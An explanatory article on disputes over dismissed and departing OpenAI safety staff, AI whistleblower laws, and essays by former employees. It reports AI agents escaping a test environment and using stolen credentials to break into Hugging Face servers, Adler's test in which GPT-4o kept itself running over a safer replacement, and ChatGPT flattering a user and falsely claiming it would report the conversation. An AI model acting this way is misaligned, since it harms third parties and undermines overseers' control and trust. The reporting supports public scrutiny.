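### Aschenbrenner's dismissal

In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said he had written an internal memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop a foreign government from stealing its model weights or its most important research secrets. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. He first shared the memo with colleagues and some of OpenAI's leaders. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to two or so board members. He said that sending it to the board angered the leadership and led human resources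 to give him a formal warning.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner the following April for leaking information. He agreed that he had shared a document of ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. He had sent it to three outside researchers for comments after removing what he considered sensitive, which he said was normal practice at the time. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

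That date doesn't seem like much of a secret, since OpenAI had already said publicly that even superintelligence "could arrive this decade". But a competitor can learn more from a company's internal planning date than from a public guess, and only someone who has seen the whole document could judge how much it revealed.

Both sides agree that Aschenbrenner shared a document, but their main dispute is whether he would have kept his job if he had not written the memo to the board. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI told him explicitly that the memo was why he was dismissed rather than given another warning. OpenAI told *The New York Times* that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure and that it disagreed with how he described its security.

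Mowshowitz, who summarised the interview in *OpenAI #8*, warned readers that they had heard only one side. He also listed another possible source of friction, which was Aschenbrenner's refusal to sign the staff letter of November 2023 when nearly all his colleagues did. That could have made him unpopular with the leadership, but it's weak evidence about why OpenAI dismissed him five months later. The formal warning would be much better evidence if it exists in writing and mentions the memo, because it would show that OpenAI had already disciplined him for going to the board.

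### The 2023 intrusion

In July 2024 *The New York Times* reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The hacker took details of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023. It decided not to tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. It didn't tell the FBI either, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government.

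The report supports part of Aschenbrenner's argument. An outsider had stolen research information from OpenAI, and if one person could do that, a foreign intelligence service probably could too. The report doesn't show that anyone could have stolen the model weights, which was his greater fear.

OpenAI's dates for this intrusion don't fit Aschenbrenner's account of the incident that prompted him to write to the board. OpenAI said it had dealt with the intrusion and informed the board before he joined the company, whereas he described an incident that happened after he had written his memo there. Either one of these accounts is mistaken or there was a second incident that OpenAI hasn't described publicly.

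### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three more safety employees in autumn 2026, which led to a similar dispute. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that in July a group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

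News of the dismissals broke on 1 October. OpenAI said it dismissed the three because they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cites early reports that some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

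A week later the three replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the committee it had set up after Leike left. In the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts on X, they gave these accounts:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter adds that OpenAI was still working out its policies during the investigation, which had no precedent.
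- Balesni had been trying to get several AI companies to agree to keep their models monitorable, meaning that people can check a model's intentions by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. He said he had kept his managers informed, discussed the work with directors and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting and then failed to remove it when she asked. She said she had opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

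They also denied giving *The Information* the material for a September article suggesting that a new design might make OpenAI's Astra model harder to monitor. They wrote that the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

On 9 October OpenAI responded that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but it didn't describe any of them or connect the dismissals to METR. OpenAI's account directly conflicts with that of Korbak, who has no document to support his because OpenAI gave him its reason aloud.

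Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". This explanation fits Wang's case least well, because the reason she gave for her dismissal had nothing to do with safety work. But dismissing someone for an accident she reported herself would be surprisingly harsh, so OpenAI either had other complaints about her or was looking for a reason to dismiss her.

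Balesni's defence closely resembles Aschenbrenner's. Both men shared material with outsiders after removing what they thought was sensitive, and both said that OpenAI's customs allowed it. This defence was slightly weaker by 2026, since anyone who remembered Aschenbrenner's dismissal knew that custom might not protect them. Korbak's position differed because OpenAI had chosen him to deal with METR, so the question is how much he was supposed to tell it.

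OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the rules that applied when each person shared information and what it says they disclosed. The three researchers made a more modest request, that OpenAI state clearly how its employees may work with outside safety organisations in future. They also asked it to keep its models monitorable and to honour Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have.

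## The "right to warn" letter of June 2024 and the laws that followed

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Leike and Krueger had criticised OpenAI's priorities and management a few weeks earlier. The thirteen asked every leading AI company to make four promises to staff who want to warn people about risks, but did not accuse any lab of a particular failing. California and the European Union have since given some of these staff legal protection, and Congress is considering a federal law.

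### The signatories' argument

The signatories acknowledged AI's potential benefits, then listed its risks, from deeper inequality and misinformation to humans losing control of AI and becoming extinct. They made the list hard for a lab to dismiss as alarmism by quoting the labs' own warnings in the footnotes, including OpenAI's statement that it would "operate as if these risks are existential".

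Their argument went like this:

- Labs know far more than the public about the risks and have little duty to share that knowledge.
- They also have a financial incentive to avoid oversight. The signatories didn't expect special forms of corporate governance to change that, which presumably included OpenAI's nonprofit board.
- Employees could inform the public, but confidentiality agreements allow them to complain only to the company that may be causing the problem.
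- Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were legal.

The last point was largely right about American law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that one federal statute protects warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger, but only from government employees. Most states protect only reports of illegal conduct, though New York goes further.

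Some signatories also wrote the letter because they feared retaliation, "given the history of such cases across the industry". Vox had revealed OpenAI's exit agreements less than three weeks earlier.

### Who signed it

Of the thirteen signatories, seven were former OpenAI employees and four still worked there. The other two were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously been at Anthropic.

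All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, as did two former ones. The former OpenAI employees who gave their names were Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Nanda was the only person to sign by name while still working at a lab. Readers can't judge what the anonymous signatories could have known, but their caution fits the letter's complaint about retaliation.

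The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. The signatories were asking for commitments from the whole industry, so Hinton's endorsement was consistent with his earlier statement that Google had acted responsibly.

### The four promises

The signatories wanted companies to promise that they would:

- neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit";
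- set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against anyone who publicly shares confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The promise about criticism would have prohibited OpenAI's exit agreements. Because the word "hindering" covers more than cancelling equity, a lab that let a critic keep their shares but barred them from every tender offer would arguably be breaking the promise too.

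Supporting open criticism would mainly help current employees. A researcher could publicly call their employer's safety plan too weak, using only published facts, without fear of being fired.

The promise about confidential information was the most radical because it asked labs to tolerate disclosures that their contracts prohibit. Suppose an employee discovers that a lab skipped a promised safety test, and no outsider knows. If the lab had an adequate anonymous process, the employee would have to use it first and could go public only if it failed. Without one, they could go public immediately. Either way, they should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, so they could reveal the skipped test but would have no reason to publish the model's design.

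### The objection about trust and secrets

Labs have a reason to resist that last promise. People working on a sensitive project have to trust each other with unfinished results and security weaknesses. If any of them could publish such material and keep their job, managers might share it with fewer people, first excluding the safety staff most likely to object. A well-meaning employee could also misjudge what is dangerous to reveal, and the disclosure could not be undone.

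A similar objection came up during the debate over California's law. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the law, told the San Francisco Public Press that if the law protected too many people, many more might use it unfairly against companies. Gandhi thought lawmakers had to take the labs' concern for their trade secrets seriously.

The signatories had partly addressed concerns about public leaks in the letter. They accepted that staff should first use a proper internal and regulatory process, so a lab could greatly reduce the risk of leaks by creating one. They also did not ask for permission to publish everything.

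This is a good answer for a lab with a trusted process, but the letter doesn't specify who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. In practice it would often be the employee, who might be wrong. The signatories also didn't expressly exclude trade secrets from this promise, though they did when they asked for open criticism. People can easily disagree about what counts as confidential, as Aschenbrenner and OpenAI did. An independent body that could rule on such questions quickly would have made the proposal much stronger.

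### What OpenAI has promised

VentureBeat described OpenAI's new Safety and Security Committee as an attempt to address recent safety concerns. Many of the company's own directors sat on the committee, so it was not the independent body that the signatories wanted to receive employees' warnings.

Jason Kwon's reply to senators that July addressed more of the letter's requests. By his account, OpenAI's anonymous "Integrity Line" already existed when four of its employees signed the letter, which asked for an anonymous process. They may have thought the line inadequate, since they wanted anonymity that staff could verify and a way to reach people outside the company. None of the commitments Kwon described would have protected someone who made confidential information public.

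### Who the new laws protect

Three sets of rules now deal with parts of the problem, one of them still only a bill.

| | California's SB 53 | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Still before Congress in August 2026 | Covers AI Act breaches from 2 August 2026 |
| Former staff | Not mentioned | Covered | Covered |
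| Contractors | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Dangers that break no law | Catastrophic risks only, for some employees | Substantial and specific dangers | Not covered |
| Who may receive a report | State attorney general, federal authorities, certain people in the company | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, certain people in the company | Employer, national authorities, sometimes the public |

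#### California

California's SB 53 gives the most protection to a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI's legal analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, found this definition hard to interpret because it could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team. Other employees can still report violations of the law, including SB 53 itself.

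SB 53's definition of "covered employee" doesn't mention former employees. The law forbids a lab to make or enforce a contract that stops a covered employee from reporting a danger to the authorities. So it probably applies to a contract someone signs while employed, but it is much less clear that it applies to exit papers signed after leaving. A court might also protect a person who reported a danger while employed and suffered for it later, but the text doesn't settle this.

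Covered employees can report a danger that breaks no law only if it comes from a "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as a model helping to create a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

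These limits exclude a lot. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her complaints and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Child safety isn't on California's list of catastrophic risks, so state law would probably protect her only if she had reported something illegal.

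An employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" in the danger. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, overstated the difficulty when she told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need a crystal ball to prove how much damage a risk would cause. But few people could confidently estimate whether a new kind of accident would injure 40 people or 60, and LawAI expected the threshold to discourage reports.

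Early drafts would have protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Legislators narrowed the bill between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before it passed. Gandhi said AI companies had pressed the office of Scott Wiener, the bill's author, to consider the harm from insiders revealing proprietary information. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he couldn't remember the details of the late changes.

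SB 53 also applies only to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two companies publicly known to qualify, OpenAI and xAI. Other labs may have passed that threshold without announcing it.

#### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and contractors and ban retaliation both during and after their employment.

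The bill would protect reports of two main kinds of problem. The first is an "AI violation", which includes breaking federal law and failing "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The second is a security weakness that could let somebody steal a state-of-the-art AI system, which is very close to what Aschenbrenner described in his memo. The bill would have protected him for telling a manager with the power to fix the weakness, and perhaps for telling the board, if a court accepted that directors work for the company, but not for sending a document to three outside researchers.

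Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2026) support the bill but want Congress to delete the words about an appropriate response. They argue that an employer could point to almost any response, however superficial, and claim that the employee was not protected. The bill partly addresses this problem by requiring only that an employee reasonably believe the company failed to respond properly. But existing federal law for government workers works without the phrase, and courts could take years to decide what it means.

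The bill has progressed slowly. It went to the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee on 15 May 2025, and Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, shows no later action. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. That month the draft of a much larger House bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, also included a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. In August Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen the proposals before passing them.

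#### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report violations of EU law. According to Koivula and Koch's guide to the Directive, it covers former workers, contractors, suppliers and job applicants. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explained that legal protection for reports of AI Act violations would not apply automatically until 2 August 2026, and that before then people would have to rely mainly on confidentiality.

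Because the Directive protects only reports of violations, it doesn't fully address the complaint that dangerous conduct may be legal. It also applies through the national laws of EU countries, so it may not protect someone working in San Francisco under a California contract.

### Contracts and equity in late 2026

SB 53 and the federal bill protect reports to particular officials and managers, but neither would ban an agreement like the one Kokotajlo refused to sign. He wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI in public. Former staff still depend mostly on the company's promise not to use such clauses.

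Sayidali and colleagues recommend a stricter approach, based on the SEC rule that OpenAI's anonymous whistleblowers relied on in 2024. Under that rule, a company can break the law by imposing an agreement that would stop people reporting to the SEC, even if it never enforces the agreement. One case led to a penalty of $18 million. The federal AI bill would only make such an agreement unenforceable against someone who had made a protected report. This would do little to help an employee who is still deciding whether to report and doesn't know that the agreement is unenforceable.

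Protection for equity is just as uncertain. The San Francisco Public Press pointed out that SB 53 doesn't mention threats to take it back. The federal bill would ban retaliation "in any other manner", which could include cancelling shares, and it offers reinstatement, double back pay and compensation. Someone who resigned, as Kokotajlo did, might have no back pay to recover, so their claim would depend on persuading a court to compensate them for the equity. Sayidali and colleagues fear that a judge could consider a private company's shares too speculative to value. Congress could remove most of the doubt by adding a sentence that names the loss of equity as a form of retaliation.

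California can fine an employer only up to $10,000 for each violation of its whistleblower rules, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. A lawsuit is a more serious threat, because if an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. That rule could matter a great deal in disputes like those at OpenAI, where the two sides disagree about why an employee was dismissed.

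### Anonymous reporting in late 2026

SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally. The developer must update whoever made a report every month and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except any whom a report accuses.

SB 53's anonymous reporting channel delivers part of what the signatories requested. But they also wanted former staff to be able to use the channel and employees to be able to verify that it was anonymous. LawAI noted that a company could probably work out who had written a report if only a small group could use the channel, and that SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid it to try. Employees can use the channel if they act in good faith, but to sue over retaliation they need reasonable cause for their belief. An honest employee with weak evidence could therefore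 use the channel correctly and still be unprotected if the company identified them.

The EU's system is more open to former employees. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) reported that current and former employees of AI model providers could use the tool to contact the European AI Office directly. The office normally has to tell them within three months what it has done in response.

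None of these arrangements gives employees a protected route to an independent organisation such as METR, although the signatories had also asked for one. The October 2026 dispute over Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR shows why staff might want clear rules, even when their job is to work with outsiders.

### Public warnings in late 2026

An employee who warns the public has the least protection, because neither SB 53 nor the federal bill expressly covers public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent. California also exempts whistleblower reports from public-records requests. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual summary of anonymized, combined information, so outsiders will learn something about how people use the law but may not learn which lab had a problem.

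That leaves public criticism largely to the companies' discretion. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) saw OpenAI's dismissals that October as evidence that this is dangerous. OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for speaking out. Koch runs AIWI and co-wrote several of the analyses cited here, so he is an advocate for stronger protection as well as an expert on it.

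Of the three sets of rules, only the EU's protects some public disclosures. According to Koivula and Koch, it does so in certain situations involving an urgent public interest or a risk of retaliation.

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add something similar to the federal bill, protecting people who go public when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. Their proposal is close to what the thirteen signatories requested, but more cautious. The signatories would have let staff go public whenever a lab lacked an adequate process of its own. Gitau and colleagues would usually require employees to try a regulator first if one could still help.

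## Essays and interviews by former OpenAI staff: Balaji, Brundage and Adler

Suchir Balaji, Miles Brundage and Steven Adler all left OpenAI between August and November 2024, and each later explained his views at length. Jan Leike had given no examples in the short resignation posts that Goldman and Kahn reported, so readers could judge his claims only by whether they trusted him. Readers of an essay can reject one step of its argument and still check the rest. Arguing from facts that anyone can look up is also less risky for former employees, who have little legal protection when they go public.

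### Balaji's argument about copyright

Balaji helped gather the internet text that OpenAI used to train GPT-4. He left in August 2024 after nearly four years at the company, according to Fortune (2024). In an interview that *The New York Times* published on 23 October, he accused OpenAI of breaking copyright law and said, "If you believe what I believe, you have to just leave the company." He had given the law little thought while the models were research projects, but changed his mind after ChatGPT began competing with the websites it was trained on.

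Balaji (2024) set out the legal argument the same day in *When does generative AI qualify for fair use?*. American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", and judges decide each case by weighing four factors. Balaji, who was not a lawyer, applied them to ChatGPT one at a time.

Balaji started with harm to the market for the original works. He cited a study that found traffic to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about 12% after ChatGPT's release. People also posted fewer questions, and the average questioner had an older account, which suggested that newcomers were leaving or not joining. Balaji acknowledged that the study found no similar decline on Reddit. Shares in Chegg, a homework-help company, fell 40% after it reported that ChatGPT was hurting its growth.

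This is decent evidence that ChatGPT drew users away from some websites. It is weaker evidence about copyright, because a website can also lose users to a better product that copied nothing from it. To connect the two, Balaji needed to show that OpenAI trained on these sites. He expressly avoided claiming that it did, and wrote that ChatGPT's training data "is not publicly known". He had helped collect that data, so he presumably knew more about it than his duty of confidentiality allowed him to publish.

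Balaji also pointed out that AI developers had signed licensing deals with Stack Overflow, Reddit, The Associated Press and News Corp. He argued that since people can sell training data, a company that takes it without paying deprives the owner of income. This argument is circular, because owners lose a fee only if the law entitles them to charge one, which is what the court has to decide.

Balaji based his argument about the purpose of the copying on the difference between using a work and replacing it. A critic who quotes a novel in a harsh review may hurt its sales, but the review doesn't replace the novel. He traced this idea from an 1841 case about a biography of George Washington to the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on Andy Warhol's use of a photograph. His own example was a programmer asking why a computer adds 0.1 and 0.2 and gets 0.30000000000000004. ChatGPT and Stack Overflow explain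 it in different words, but someone who has read one explanation doesn't need the other.

That example is persuasive evidence of competition. However, copyright protects the wording of an explanation, not the facts in it, so OpenAI could reply that ChatGPT took only facts, which anyone may use.

Balaji gave little weight to the nature of the copied works. Most online text has some protection, though factual writing has less than fiction. The last factor, the amount copied, depends on whether a judge considers ChatGPT's training or its output. Training copies entire works, which counts against OpenAI, but ChatGPT rarely reproduces them, which could count in OpenAI's favour. Balaji thought that looking only for reproduced text was too generous, because copyright also protects an author's creative choices. He tried to measure how much information from the copied works ends up in ChatGPT's answers.

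### How much of an output comes from the training data

Balaji borrowed his measure from information theory, which measures information in bits. A fair coin toss carries one bit. The entropy of a text is the average amount of information it carries, so predictable text has low entropy. Claude Shannon, who founded the field, estimated that ordinary English has an entropy of between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

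Call the training data X and the model's outputs Y. Balaji wanted to know how much information they share, as a fraction of the information in the training data:

(H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(X)

H(X) is the entropy of the training text. H(Y|X) is the entropy of the outputs once the model has trained on that text, and it is usually easy to estimate. H(Y) is the entropy of the outputs across all the datasets that the model could have trained on, which nobody can calculate in practice. Balaji got round this by assuming that H(Y) is at least as large as H(X). He reasoned that a model that fits its data perfectly has the same entropy as the data, while one that fits poorly may add noise. On that assumption, the fraction is at least:

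1 − H(Y|X) / H(X)

Balaji's estimate for a few sample ChatGPT answers was 73% to 94%. He used a value of 0.95 bits per character for English in the essay. At that value, an answer averaging 0.26 bits per character gives about 73%, and one averaging 0.06 gives about 94%.

Balaji demonstrated the idea by giving GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, extra training on Shakespeare. After one pass through the text, the model produced new but incoherent lines. After five, it mixed memorised lines with new ones, and after ten it reproduced the beginning of *Coriolanus*. He thought ChatGPT's answers were predictable mainly because of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers people prefer. This discourages random guesses, since they are often false.

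The percentages are less exact than they look. The 73% answer would fall to 57% if English had only 0.6 bits per character, and rise to 80% if it had 1.3.

A bigger problem is that text can be predictable for reasons other than copying. The answer to a sum, for example, is highly predictable, but nobody owns it. If OpenAI trained a model to answer every question with the same sentence, written by its own staff, the outputs would have zero entropy and the formula would give 100%, even though no outside author had contributed. Balaji's assumption about H(Y) fails in that case, and he acknowledged that reinforcement learning could make his figure too high in this way. The formula also treats the training data as a single block, whereas copyright applies to individual works.

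Balaji called his estimate "a pretty rough analysis" and needed to show only that the share was more than trivial. The estimate does not measure the proportion of ChatGPT's output that infringes copyright. The Shakespeare experiment shows that a model can absorb a lot of a text through repetition. Balaji concluded that none of the four factors seemed to favour OpenAI, and that similar arguments applied to many other AI products.

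### OpenAI's reply and the copyright cases

OpenAI told *The New York Times* that it trained its models on publicly available data, that fair use and long-standing precedents protected this training, and that American competitiveness depended on it. The company was repeating its usual defence and didn't address Balaji's point about substitutes.

Legal scholars also disagree about whether training is fair use. Sag (2024), in *Fairness and Fair Use in Generative AI*, argued that it generally is, as long as models do not pass on the original expression in their training data to new audiences. Charlesworth (2025), in *Generative AI’s Illusory Case for Fair Use*, rejected the industry's argument that a model learns only information that copyright doesn't protect. Balaji tried to quantify what they disagree about, but his calculation can't separate an author's expression from plain facts.

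In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled that AI companies had made fair use of books in training. Lee (2025), a law professor who discussed both decisions before a Senate subcommittee, described sharp disagreement among judges. William Alsup, ruling in a case against Anthropic, compared the authors' fear of competition to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of harm to their market, but he thought that AI could flood the market with competing works and that copying works to train it would often be illegal.

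Chhabria's reasoning is much closer to Balaji's and suggests that authors need evidence like the Stack Overflow study for their own works. Neither judge accepted lost licence fees for training as harm to authors.

The suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026, according to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026), so there was still no ruling on whether Balaji was right about ChatGPT. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reported that an appeals court had ruled in September against ROSS Intelligence, which had used summaries of legal cases from Westlaw to train a rival search tool. That looks like the substitution Balaji described, but the court distinguished the tool from generative AI. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle separate claims about pirated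 books.

Balaji died in San Francisco in November 2024, aged 26. The city's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, and the police found no evidence of foul play. His parents dispute the suicide ruling. They commissioned a private autopsy and sued the city for its records.

### Brundage's reasons for leaving

Brundage also announced his departure on 23 October 2024. He had spent more than six years at OpenAI and advised its executives and board on how ready the company and the world were for AGI. Brundage, in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, called this "essentially my dream job" and explained why he was giving it up:

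- He wanted to publish more freely. OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people reviewed its publications, that he couldn't write about everything he thought important.
- He wanted to be less biased, and to seem so. He thought people were right to question policy advice from someone whose employer stood to profit.
- He had already told OpenAI's leaders much of what he thought they needed to do, and believed he could do more for the rest of the world from outside.

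Brundage considered some limits on publishing reasonable and had helped to write OpenAI's policies, although his first reason sounds like a complaint about censorship. Fortune compared that reason with Altman's earlier anger at Helen Toner, then a board member, over a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI.

Brundage's best-known statement was that OpenAI, its competitors and the world were not ready for AGI. He immediately added that OpenAI's leaders probably wouldn't disagree, and that being unready now is different from being on course to be unready when AGI arrives. He also called recent additions to the board a step in the right direction and encouraged most people who could work at OpenAI to do so. The statement reads like an accusation when quoted alone, but these qualifications make it closer to a progress report. A short resignation post would have had little room for them.

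He was more critical of the incentives facing the whole industry. He argued that companies tend to cut corners on safety because each expects its competitors to do so and can't check whether they have. He wanted governments to regulate frontier AI and to help find ways for a company to prove that its systems are safe without revealing its secrets. He said this criticism was not about OpenAI in particular.

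Brundage wrote almost nothing in the essay about what OpenAI was doing wrong. He said he had told the executives and the board about the gaps in the company's readiness, but he didn't list them. It is useful to know that a well-placed adviser considered the gaps "substantial", but outsiders can't check his assessment.

OpenAI broke up Brundage's AGI Readiness team when he left, five months after it dissolved the Superalignment team. The economic researchers moved under the company's new chief economist, and the others joined various teams. Rosie Campbell, who worked on frontier policy, resigned soon afterwards. Obsolete's *End of an Era* noted that Brundage had buried the news of the breakup in his announcement, and took his departure as a sign that the old OpenAI was dead. Brundage did not express that view, and wrote that he was excited to see OpenAI invest more in safety.

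### The dispute over GPT-2

Brundage was blunter a few months after leaving OpenAI. In March 2025 the company wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it had once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden leap. If that were true, it said, it would make sense to treat existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as it had done with GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI now expected gradual progress and preferred to learn by releasing each system and studying how people used it, a method it calls iterative deployment.

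Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, replied on X that OpenAI was rewriting its history. He said the release had been fully consistent with iterative deployment and had nothing to do with expecting a sudden leap to AGI.

The facts partly support both sides. In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it would not release the full GPT-2 model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and produce spam. It released a version less than a tenth of that size, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI's stated fears were about misuse of GPT-2 itself, and the gradual release looks very much like iterative deployment, so Brundage was right about both points.

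But OpenAI didn't describe a staged release until May. In February it had promised only to discuss its approach again in six months, and many researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger. By November the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", which supports its later view that it had been more cautious than GPT-2 required. Brundage accepted that releasing the model at once would probably have been fine, but argued that nobody could have known this beforehand. He had co-written OpenAI's report on the release, so he was also defending his own work.

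Brundage worried mainly about what the new account implied for future models. He thought OpenAI was treating concerns as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and called that a very dangerous attitude to advanced AI. Staff rarely have such evidence before a release, because much of it comes from what happens afterwards.

### Adler's tests and his request for evidence

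Adler left OpenAI in mid-November 2024 after four years of safety work and said nothing publicly until late January 2025. He then wrote on X that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development". He called the race to AGI a very risky gamble and said no lab had solved alignment. Fortune (2025) used the words "very risky gamble" in reporting his departure. Adler argued that even a responsible lab would feel pressure to speed up if others cut corners.

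That statement warned about the whole industry. It made no specific accusations against OpenAI and no claims that readers could check. For later essays in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, Adler instead ran experiments and reported the results.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that made the model flatter users excessively, and admitted that it had no specific test for this before release. Adler ran existing public tests on the corrected version and found that it still behaved strangely and sometimes contradicted users for no good reason. His experiment showed that such tests were easy to run, which made OpenAI's failure to use one harder to excuse.

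A month later he tested whether GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, would protect itself at a user's expense. He told it to act as software that scuba divers relied on for their safety, and gave it the choice of letting a safer program replace it or only pretending to. GPT-4o kept itself running in up to 72% of trials, but in only 18% when he worded the prompt differently, so the results reflect the prompt as much as the model. They also don't show what GPT-4o would do in a real product. Still, anyone with access to the model could repeat the experiment, which wasn't possible with Leike's complaint about safety culture.

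Adler then studied the case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian who spent three weeks in May 2025 talking to ChatGPT and became convinced that he had made a revolutionary discovery in mathematics. Adler obtained the full transcript and analysed 200 of ChatGPT's messages with automated checks that OpenAI had helped develop. More than 85% showed unwavering agreement with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was special. ChatGPT also told Brooks that it would report the conversation to OpenAI, which it could not do. Adler's analysis shows that OpenAI had tools that could have flagged the conversation, though a single case doesn't show how common such episodes are.

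On 14 October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" linked to ChatGPT and would soon allow erotic content for adults. Adler responded two weeks later in *The New York Times*. He had led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021, when it dealt with violent sexual stories in a customer's game. He asked OpenAI to prove that it had fixed the mental-health problem. OpenAI had figures on how common mental-health harms were, and he asked it to publish them regularly so that outsiders could see whether the harms were falling.

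The day before, OpenAI had released data estimating that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, those figures come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI also reported that an update had reduced undesirable responses in such conversations by 65% to 80%.

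Adler welcomed OpenAI's data but pointed out that the company had given no earlier figures for comparison, and he wanted to see a monthly trend. Better responses to people in distress are an improvement, but they don't show that fewer people are in distress or that ChatGPT has stopped making some of them worse. The figures also can't show how many of these users would have been unwell anyway, so even a monthly trend would answer only part of the question. Still, the request was modest, and OpenAI could have met it without revealing anything about how its models work. By then Adler had also signed the court brief by twelve former employees.

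### Robinson on trial and error as a safety method

David Robinson criticized iterative deployment itself in his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", published in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches.

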